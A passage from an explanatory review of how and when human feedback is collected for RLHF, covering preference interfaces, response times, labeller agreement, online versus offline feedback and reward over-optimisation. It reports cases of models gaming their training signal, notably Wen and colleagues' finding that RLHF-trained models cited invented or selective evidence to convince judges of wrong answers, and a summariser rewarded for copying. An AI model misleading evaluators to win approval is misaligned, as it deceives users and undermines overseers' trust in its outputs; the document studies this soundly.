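A labeller usually knows why one clip is better, but a plain comparison doesn't record the reason. In another version of the car-racing experiment, the labeller first said whether each clip was safe. If only one was safe, the program recorded a 100% preference for it. If both were safe and the labeller preferred one, the program recorded a 75% preference, so that safety had more influence on the reward model than speed.

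This added 0.8 seconds per question. The resulting car left the road significantly less often than cars trained on plain comparisons, though it tended to score fewer points. It still almost never left the road when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars had stayed on the road, but it failed when more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe driving were wrong.

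Another way to save time is to compare groups of behaviours. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface that arranges a robot's behaviours in a tree, with similar ones close together. The user picks two groups and says which is better, and the program turns that judgement into several pairwise preferences.

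Ten people who used reinforcement learning at work tried this tool and an ordinary pairwise tool on a hopping robot. They gave feedback for 21 minutes with each tool, in seven three-minute rounds, and the models retrained for about two minutes after each round. A behaviour shown at the start of a round could therefore influence the next set of videos about five minutes later, which is a very short delay for work with human judges.

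The group tool produced 86.7% more preferences than comparing pairs did in the same time, and a slightly smaller share of them were wrong according to the true reward (10.8% against 12.8%). The average final reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. In three demonstrations they ran themselves, the researchers collected 601 preferences in 35 minutes, 616 in 40 and 1,032 in 34, or about 920 to 1,820 an hour.

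Those hourly rates aren't comparable with the ones in the table, because preferences derived from a single group judgement overlap a lot. In simulations by Kompatscher and colleagues that limited every method to the same number of preferences, groups chosen by the program led to worse policies than ordinary pairs. Groups chosen by a simulated user, who could see the true reward when choosing, did better than pairs, though not significantly. The gain from groups seems to come from collecting many preferences quickly and perhaps from letting people choose what to compare.

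A program can also tell the judge which information it lacks. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that carries coffee and learns first from demonstrations. People who demonstrate a task can't attend to everything at once, so they might keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from a bystander. The program keeps its estimates for the features of the task that people demonstrated well, discards its estimates for those they neglected, and sets its estimates for those that don't matter close to zero. Its questions then concentrate on the features it has no estimates for. It can also name the neglected feature and ask the judge to focus on it.

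Twelve participants answered ten questions on each of two tasks, with and without each of these changes. Both changes made the learned reward significantly more accurate, and they worked better together. Naming the feature also made questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload. But participants did not significantly prefer it, and one said they liked balancing the features themselves.

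This was close to a best case, because the researchers told participants the robot's goals and gave the program the correct list of neglected features. In simulations, naming the feature helped at first but could hinder the program's learning later. If a judge considers only the distance to the bystander, the program can't learn from the answers how to weigh that distance against a spilled cup.

In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) change the scene as well as the clips. For a delivery robot, their program might replace grass with gravel on an imagined map so that two possible rewards lead to visibly different routes. Participants reported less mental workload than with earlier methods.

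### Using the time an answer takes

Quick answers tend to go with strong preferences, so the time a judge takes is a free source of information. Psychologists explain the connection with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in reward, r, and random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses A when the total reaches a and chooses B when it reaches −a, so a larger a means a more cautious judge. The model leads to two formulas, which Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) use in *Preference Learning with Response Time*:

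P(judge prefers A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2ar)]

average time = a · tanh(ar) / r

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the reward difference multiplied by 2a. The second covers only the time spent deciding, and the time spent watching or reading comes on top. With a = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Reward difference r | Chance of preferring A | Average deciding time | Untimed answers worth one timed answer |
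|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

The last column follows from the large-sample error formulas of Sawarni and colleagues. For many answers to pairs with the same difference r, it equals sinh(2r) / (2r), where sinh(x) is half of exp(x) − exp(−x). Between r = 2 and r = 3, the choices barely change, but the deciding time falls by almost a third. Timing therefore helps most when one option is obviously better, because the choices then give the least information about how much better it is. Timing adds nothing when the two options are equally good.

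When a program learns rewards from choices alone, the guarantees on its accuracy require far more comparisons as the range of rewards grows. Sawarni and colleagues addressed this by also using how long people take to choose. They proved that for linear rewards, the error of the usual method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially when timing is included. Their method also limits the error that results when the program's estimate of the average time is somewhat wrong. It beat the usual method in every test, including one with real generated images, but a program simulated all the choices and times using the drift-diffusion model itself.

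Some people read slowly and some questions are long, so a slow answer does not necessarily mean a weak preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the times within a group of comparable answers, such as those from one annotator. If an annotator answered one question in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3, the reward model learns to predict a larger difference in reward for the first. With simulated times, the method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match a model trained on choices alone. For language models, the researchers used agreement between annotators instead of time to indicate the strength of a preference.

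Timing may also help when judges have different preferences. Suppose 70% of judges prefer answer A by 0.5 points and 30% prefer answer B by 2 points. The average preference is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.25, which favours B. But with a = 1, judges would choose A 51.7% of the time, so a reward model fitted to enough of these choices would rank A higher. Decision times would add information that the choices lack, because the judges who prefer B would decide about twice as fast as the others.

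*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that weights each answer by its response time so that the weighted average approaches the true average preference. It works even if every judge is anonymous and answers only once. It assumes that all judges share the same caution level a, which it estimates from the response times. On a set of real decisions between rewards at different dates, the method did as well as a version given a in advance, while the method based on choices alone kept a bias that more data didn't remove.

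None of these studies has used people's real answering times to train a robot or a language model. According to Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, the standard preference datasets for language models don't record these times, although recording them would be easy. They also point out that even experiments not designed to study response times have time stamps from which researchers can recover them. For long texts, the time spent reading could hide the few seconds spent deciding. A paid labeller who hurries would also look like someone with strong opinions, so giving fast answers more weight without checking their quality could be risky.

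### Agreement and price when people judge text

For most text nobody knows the true reward, so researchers measure how often labellers agree. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the labellers who compared responses for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

If each question had one right answer and labellers missed it independently and equally often, 73% agreement would mean that each labeller was wrong 16% of the time. A comparison would then carry at most 0.36 bits, by the formula for noisy answers. Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency rather than different tastes. Even for strong preferences, the ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with their own earlier choices only about as often as InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another, though the tasks differed.

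Experts judge more slowly and no more reliably. If the intended ranking of the legal documents was correct, the lawyers were right in 66.9% of comparisons. In that case, each comparison provided at most 0.084 bits of information, and an hour of a lawyer's time provided less than three bits. A contractor who compared robot clips in 2017 gave several hundred answers in an hour, and most of them were probably right.

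The lawyers' comparisons would cost 23 cents each at the minimum wage, but $3.20 at $100 an hour. Lambert estimates that one human preference for language-model training costs $1 or more, and sometimes over $10. Even at $1 each, the 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost $5,000 instead of $36, so each comparison avoided saves far more money for text than it did for games.

### Whether judges get worse as the system improves

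As a policy improves, it makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the people judging it face harder comparisons. In the car-racing study, a second person answered the same 600 questions. Among the questions that both answered, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs in which at least one car did something unsafe and on 23% of the pairs in which both drove safely. Three quarters of all these pairs showed unsafe driving, so they disagreed on 7% overall. At these rates, if the car improved until only one pair in ten showed unsafe driving, the same two people would disagree on about 21%.

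The judges in this example are as good as before. They disagree more because no easy questions are left, but this does little harm, since ranking two good drives in the wrong order loses little reward. It would be more serious if the faults remained and judges stopped noticing them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about long texts and solve programming problems, using rewards that stood in for human approval. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After training, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions about texts and by 18 for the programs. Some wrong answers cited invented or selective evidence, and some faulty programs passed the simple tests evaluators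 wrote.

According to a later re-examination, bugs in the training setup caused these results. If so, the experiment doesn't show that properly implemented training on human approval makes a model misleading, and the two percentages can't be used to predict what would happen to a commercial model. A model trained on a faulty signal may fail to become more accurate simply because the signal gave it no way to improve.

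Whatever effect the bugs had on the two sets of answers, people accepted a much larger share of the wrong ones from the trained models. A judge's error rate therefore depends on the answers being judged, and a rate measured early in training may be too low later on. Proofs that assume a fixed pattern of errors don't account for this.

Other evidence shows that people can reward the appearance of success. In 2017, people approved of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, and the lawyers may have partly rewarded length. Labellers of summaries have rewarded copying because it was easy to check, and users' approval has misled a product team at OpenAI. These cases don't show how quickly judges get worse during training, or whether they usually do.

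To find out, researchers would need to save several versions of a model from a correctly implemented training run and have the same people judge answers from all of them, without knowing which version wrote each answer. The questions would need known correct answers, and the judges would need the same amount of time for each answer they judge. Developers could run a simpler check during ordinary training by mixing in new responses whose quality they have already verified at length and tracking whether the labellers' error rate rises.

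## Language-model experiments on when feedback is collected

The Pong policy trained only on early comparisons learned from judgements of a player that mostly missed the ball. A language model writes fluent text before anyone gives it feedback, so early judgements might stay useful for longer. Researchers at OpenAI in 2019 and at Anthropic in 2022 tested this by having people judge responses from later versions of the model as well as from the original. Judgements of the later versions seemed to help with summaries and open-ended conversation, but not with simple matters of style.

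In most later research described as "online", the model writes new responses during training, but a fixed reward model scores them and people add no new judgements. These experiments measure the value of fresh responses but provide little evidence about how soon people need to see them.

### Style and summaries

Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is very small by current standards. In two of their four tasks, the model wrote continuations of about 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) for passages from books. Labellers picked the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two tasks, the model summarised Reddit posts and news articles.

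Some models were trained on offline feedback, which covered only the starting model's responses, and others on online feedback, which also covered the current policy's responses. In both cases, the policy generated new responses during training and the reward model scored them, so the two methods differed only in the human feedback.

For the style tasks, 5,000 offline comparisons were enough to train a model that labellers preferred to the starting model 88% of the time for happy text and 86% for descriptive text. Neither using 20,000 comparisons nor collecting feedback online made a clear difference. Labellers preferred the offline model to the online one 50% of the time for happy text and 48% for descriptive text.

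This is a little surprising, because the happy-text policy had moved far from the starting model. The KL divergence between them was about 10, so a typical continuation from the new policy had become about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely. The reward model still gave useful scores, although no one had judged the new policy's writing. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that this may be because style takes little data to learn, since language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few labelled examples.

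The researchers also tried a simulated judge, a program trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. A smaller model needed 20,000 to 60,000 of the judge's answers to do nearly as well as a model trained directly on the judge's scores. 77% of the time, people preferred the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to one trained on the judge's scores.

The summarization models were trained on up to 60,000 comparisons. Three labellers judged each of 1,024 texts, and a majority vote determined which model won. The table shows the share of texts on which the model trained on 60,000 online comparisons won. The supervised model was trained to imitate summaries written by people.

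| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised model with 60,000 comparisons added | 80% | 74% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Online model, 15,000 comparisons | 79% | 47% |
| Online model, 30,000 comparisons | 40% | 62% |
| Offline model, 60,000 comparisons | 64% | 65% |

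The evidence for online feedback is in the last row, which shows that labellers clearly preferred the online models. With 1,024 texts, the choice of texts could shift these figures by only about three points either way. The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for the Reddit posts, with no explanation for the difference.

It is less clear that online feedback was the reason. Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs varied considerably and that repeating them with human labellers was expensive. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 comparisons beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. If chance can put the model with twice the data 10 points below even, it could also account for much of online feedback's 14-point advantage. The similar result on news articles makes the advantage more believable. Online feedback also increased the news summaries' word overlap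 with human-written ones, but the researchers note that this difference could be largely noise.

### How the models learned to copy

Labellers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human ones 96% of the time, which should have been a warning. When Ziegler and colleagues looked more closely, they found that the model mostly copied. It took 71% of its sentences whole from the source text on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. It did show some skill in selecting what to copy. Of all its Reddit summaries, 28% began with the first three words of the post, but this fell to 0.2% when the post opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "hello" or "so".

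The copying model's summaries were more accurate than the starting model's. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model for each type of text. The copying model got 26 right on Reddit posts and 29 on news articles, while the starting model got 6 right on each. The instructions told labellers to penalise false statements but didn't mention copying. The starting model sometimes copied, its copied summaries were accurate, and labellers picked them, so training made copying more common.

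This doesn't explain why labellers also preferred copied sentences to accurate summaries written by people. They chose the first three sentences of news articles over the human-written summaries 89% of the time. The researchers think that some labellers were checking mainly for copying, because this is a quick way to confirm that a summary is true. Such a labeller will choose an article's first three sentences over a good paraphrase.

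Ziegler and colleagues say they failed to detect the copying because collecting feedback online made quality control harder. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, mixed in test questions on which trusted labellers had agreed, and removed people who did badly on them. The test questions used text written by the starting model. As the policy changed, its summaries looked less like the test material, so the test became a worse check on how well people labelled them. By the time Scale AI identified a poor labeller, some of that person's answers could already have been used to train the reward model.

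A slower schedule would have given them time to look, but that might not have been enough. The instructions allowed copying, so a careful labeller who followed them could still have rewarded it.

Low agreement also made bad labelling hard to recognise. Chance agreement on the best of four options is 25%. Two labellers agreed 38% of the time on happy continuations and 46% on Reddit summaries, while two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time on the continuations and 61% on the summaries. A researcher and a labeller agreed on only 38% of the Reddit summaries. The labellers may have shared a standard that the researchers didn't, though the samples are too small to be sure.

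### A flipped sign

In one overnight training run, a code change mistakenly reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce the text that the reward model scored lowest. This would usually result in gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the output stayed close to natural language.

The model's task was to write happy continuations of a passage, and the instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low. However, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

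Faster feedback would not have helped here, because the program would have used even correct, timely answers to find the worst possible text. More accurate answers would probably have made the result worse. A labeller could easily have seen that something was wrong, but could only choose the best of four continuations. The researchers suggest giving every labeller a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota's assembly workers can pull to halt the line.

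### The case for batches

After these experiments, Ziegler and colleagues argued against fully online collection, even though they thought it had produced their best summaries. Besides the trouble with quality control, they noted that collecting answers, fitting the reward model and training the policy all ran together, so a bug in any one of them broke the whole process. It was also hard to study one part while the others kept changing, and the team often had to switch to offline training to find a fault.

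They recommended collecting feedback in batches instead, with the reward model fixed while the policy trains between rounds of labelling. Developers can wait much longer for a batch than for an online answer, which leaves time to check the labellers' work. They can also refit the reward model to all the answers so far and use standard methods for choosing informative questions in batches.

The 2019 experiments didn't test this proposal. The team had expected online feedback to be crucial, so even the offline comparisons came from labellers who had to return their labels quickly. The offline models were therefore never trained on slower, more careful labelling, and the results in the table may understate how well offline feedback can work.

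### Weekly updates at Anthropic

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. Roughly once a week, the team added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and gave the crowdworkers the new policies to chat with. After about five weeks, the team had 22,000 new comparisons, or about 4,400 a week. Bai and colleagues call this "online", but it is closer to the batches that Ziegler and colleagues had recommended.

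They updated because a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy improves. To show this, they split their earlier comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy on the scores from one of the two models. Both models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. New comparisons of the best available responses should help a reward model distinguish good responses from very good ones.

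Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from the weekly loop to the earlier ones, but the newer models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The team therefore ran a controlled experiment with identical settings and two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the original model. The other had about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the original model, the weekly loop, and rejection sampling, in which a model writes several responses (most often 16) and a reward model picks the best. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed dataset.

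Compared with the 2019 result, this is better evidence that judgements of newer responses are more useful than the same number of judgements of old ones. Both policies generated fresh responses during training, so only the human data differed. But a third of the mixed set came from rejection sampling, which needs no weekly updates, and we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from that third. Bai and colleagues also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would favour the later data. They didn't test daily or monthly updates, so we don't know whether weekly updates were fast enough or faster than necessary.

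The reward models were less accurate at ranking responses from later policies. The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices correctly 74% of the time for the original model's responses, 70% for those from rejection sampling and 67% for those from the weekly loop. Its predictions of how much the policies would improve also didn't match the crowdworkers' judgments, partly because the policies' responses had become different from those it was trained on.

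The weekly loop covered only helpfulness. For harmlessness, crowdworkers had earlier tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response each time. However often these choices were collected, a reward model could learn from them what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful answer to a dangerous or sensitive question looks like. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and concluded that they should also collect comparisons in which crowdworkers choose the best response.

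### Fresh responses with a fixed reward model

Direct preference optimisation and other methods that train a policy on stored comparisons take little compute, but the resulting models usually do worse than models trained on responses they generate during training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*.

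The training runs used a model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, in place of human judges. This model relabelled four public datasets. The offline policies trained directly on the relabelled comparisons. For the online policies, a smaller reward model learned from the same comparisons, then judged pairs of responses that each policy wrote during training. Both kinds used the same training formula.

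Online training did better on all four datasets. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more often, and their best results were higher. The difference was large for summaries and helpful conversation and smaller for the other two datasets. Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
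| Online training covers more varied responses | Train offline on all the responses from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The stored responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy at this with its win rate | Higher accuracy didn't go with better writing |
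| The formula contrasts a better and a worse response, which may suit stored data badly | Imitate only the better response in each pair | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The policies are too small | Train policies with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed but remained |

Variety in the data may still explain part of the gap between online and offline training. When the policy only imitated the better response, offline training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so variety seems to matter more in that case. Variety also explained more of the gap for larger policies on two of three datasets.

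The shuffling test is the most informative about timing. If the offline policy receives the online run's data in the original order, it goes through the same training and ends up practically identical to the online one. The same labeled responses are much less useful in random order. A little shuffling did no harm, but more of it lowered performance. A policy therefore seems to learn most from responses that resemble its current outputs, though the match doesn't have to be exact. Consistent with this, offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

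A policy can get this benefit without new human judgements, by learning from a reward model's scores of its fresh responses. But Tang and colleagues also found that the reward model became less accurate during online training, as the policy's responses became less like those the reward model was trained on.

### Judging as the easier task

It is surprising that fresh responses help when a fixed reward model scores them. The reward model was trained only on the stored comparisons, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that generating more responses can't add information about what people want. They proved that online and offline training have the same best solution under idealised conditions, mainly that the reward models and the policies can represent exactly the same set of preferences.

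In practice they still found a gap. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using direct preference optimisation in every case. For the online version, a model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the share of summaries that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as the judge, preferred to human-written ones:

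| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline, two passes | 52.2% | not given |
| Online, from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline, then online | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that judging is often easier than writing. In their example of a maze, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every point. A small number of comparisons may be enough to learn the checking rule but not the turns. Once the reward model has learned the rule, the policy can find the turns by practice. Offline training has to learn the turns directly from the comparisons, which takes more data.

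If this is right, the advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. The researchers tested two such cases. In the first, models wrote two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by only about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was the overlap with a particular human-written summary. A perfect judge would have to know that summary, and could therefore write it out. Online training brought no improvement in this case. A second offline pass helped slightly, so the models hadn't already reached the highest possible score.

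Two other results are consistent with this. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries nearly as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Adding posts without human comparisons nearly tripled the practice data but barely helped.

I find the explanation plausible for summaries, but two-word summaries differ from ordinary ones in many ways, and the researchers claim only that they found the least evidence against it. It also doesn't obviously explain the shuffling result of Tang and colleagues, where the labels came from the reward model and most of the benefit still disappeared. The two findings may be compatible, because in the experiments of Swamy and colleagues, each round of practice used responses from the policy about to be trained, so the responses were close to what it was currently writing.

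A policy can therefore keep improving for a while on judgements people have already given. This reduces the number of new answers needed, but it also means the policy can keep changing when no one is looking at its responses.

### How old a response may be

Writing responses takes a lot of computing time, and in the simplest arrangement training stops while the model writes. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed training the policy on one set of responses while a slightly older copy writes the next set and a reward model labels them. An earlier summary of the work, *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning*, reports training an 8-billion-parameter chatbot in half the usual time with no loss of quality. An online form of direct preference optimisation was least affected by training on old responses, and larger policies were less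 affected than smaller ones.

Researchers measure a response's age by the number of training steps between the policy version that wrote it and the version that learns from it. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of this lag. First, developers may choose to only occasionally update the copy that writes responses. Second, even if they update it after every step, transferring the new version, writing the responses and moving them through the queue all take time.

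Moderate lag seems to do little harm. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared fully online training with a "semi-online" version that updates the copy of the model that writes responses only from time to time. The two performed about equally well on mathematics with checkable answers and on following open-ended instructions, and both did much better than offline training. But *AsyncFlow* (2025) describes a threshold beyond which performance falls as the gap between versions grows.

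The usual correction weights each old response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. When the lag is large, a few responses can get very large weights. Suppose 99 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100. The effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, or 199² / 10,099 = 3.9, so the 100 responses provide about as much reliable information as four equally weighted ones.

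Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a collapse in the effective sample size reliably predicts when training will become erratic. Their method takes smaller training steps when this number falls, and it remained stable with responses 128 steps old. The method in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) can learn from responses written at any point in training, as long as some recent ones are mixed in. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) tests a penalty for moving too far from a recent policy, in experiments where the copy of the model that writes responses is updated only once every 64 steps.

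Much of this work uses mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. The reward stays accurate as the policy changes, so only the responses can become outdated. When a reward model stands in for people, it becomes outdated too. Weights based on how likely two versions of the policy are to write a given response can't correct this, because they contain no information about what people would think of new kinds of response.

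The second kind of lag can be much longer than the first. In the summarization experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy trained on about 3,900 batches of responses. Their schedule suggests that the reward model stayed fixed for the last 22% of training. If so, the final policy had trained on about 870 batches since a human answer last changed its reward. Every response in those batches was new, and Ziegler and colleagues called this training online.

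## Language-model experiments on training too far against one reward model

Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy for 870 batches without a new human answer. Whether that was too many depends on how much training a set of comparisons can support before people need to supply new ones.

To study over-optimisation, researchers have to measure the true quality of responses at many points in many training runs, which would take far more human judgements than the training itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a simulated judge, and most later studies of over-optimisation start from that work.

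### A large reward model as the judge

The experiment used scores from a "gold" reward model as the true reward. OpenAI had trained this 6-billion-parameter model on human comparisons for InstructGPT.

1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both responses, and the program recorded the one with the higher score as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 10,000 for testing.
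3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from these comparisons. They played the part of the reward model in ordinary training, and the researchers call them proxies.
4. The researchers optimised responses against one fixed proxy and recorded both scores as the policy moved away from its starting point.

They optimised with reinforcement learning (PPO) and with rejection sampling, here called best-of-n because the proxy picks the best of n responses. Best-of-n involves no training, but it changes the distribution of responses, and its KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n (all logarithms here are natural). The divergence is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

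With either method, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 responses and an answer about a tornado from 100. The tornado answer had a higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Results for a single prompt are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

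### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R(d) the gain in gold score over the starting model. These formulas fitted the averages well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both differ between the two methods. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.

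The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n this is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain has gone at d = exp(α/β), which is always about 2.7 times as far. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the curve for reinforcement learning looks like this:

| d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
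|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 (peak) |
| 15 | 225 | 2.81 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.01 |
| 35 | 1,225 | −2.33 |

Whatever the coefficients, a policy that stops at half the ideal distance gets 85% of the possible gain, while one that goes twice the ideal distance gets 61%. A developer who doesn't know the ideal distance should therefore stop early.

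Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the gain peaked after 1,000 steps, then under the formula it would fall to zero after about 2,700.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

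Optimising against a flawed reward model doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. A reward model that adds the same constant to every score, for example, still ranks all responses correctly and does no harm. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Khalaf and colleagues showed that the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, depending on how the reward model's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

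Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mainly because the policy produces responses unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. Random errors alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width, half of any gain in the score is real, so the true reward still rises, but more slowly than the score. More comparisons of the original responses would probably reduce the noise, but correcting the error about length requires comparisons that include the very long answers.

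### What moves the peak

The researchers varied the size of the proxy reward model while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the proxy's size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small fall in β moves the peak a long way because the peak's position depends exponentially on β. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.30 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 20.1 and raises the highest gain from 3.1 to 5.0.

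Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, though α and β changed too irregularly to fit a simple rule. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same 2,000 four times did not help at all.

Somewhat reassuringly, a larger policy did not start to overoptimize the reward model sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. However, this comparison covered only two sizes, and the researchers warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

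At any given distance from the starting model, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores but not measurably higher gold scores. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, which had about the same effect as stopping training early. This is useful if the policy settles near the peak gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that these results may depend on their training settings.

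Collecting new comparisons during training should also postpone the fall, although in the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) the benefit levelled off after about three rounds. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes refitting the reward model to the old comparisons after each update of the policy, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. This takes no extra human time, but it adds no new information about what people want.

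### The same curve without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

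With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after seeing a quarter of the comparisons and got worse as they trained on the rest. Training can therefore go too far before a model has seen every comparison once. The smallest models showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately, while the largest showed little or none with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so this experiment supports the general shape of the curve more than either exact formula.

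Rafailov and colleagues explain the fall by noting that the comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the starting model writes A and B equally often. One judge prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B have changed relative to each other. A policy that writes A and B half the time each therefore reaches the minimum loss, and so does one that almost always writes C, as long as it still writes A and B equally often. In a small artificial task, all three training methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while both of the compared sequences became less likely.

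### How far a given number of comparisons goes

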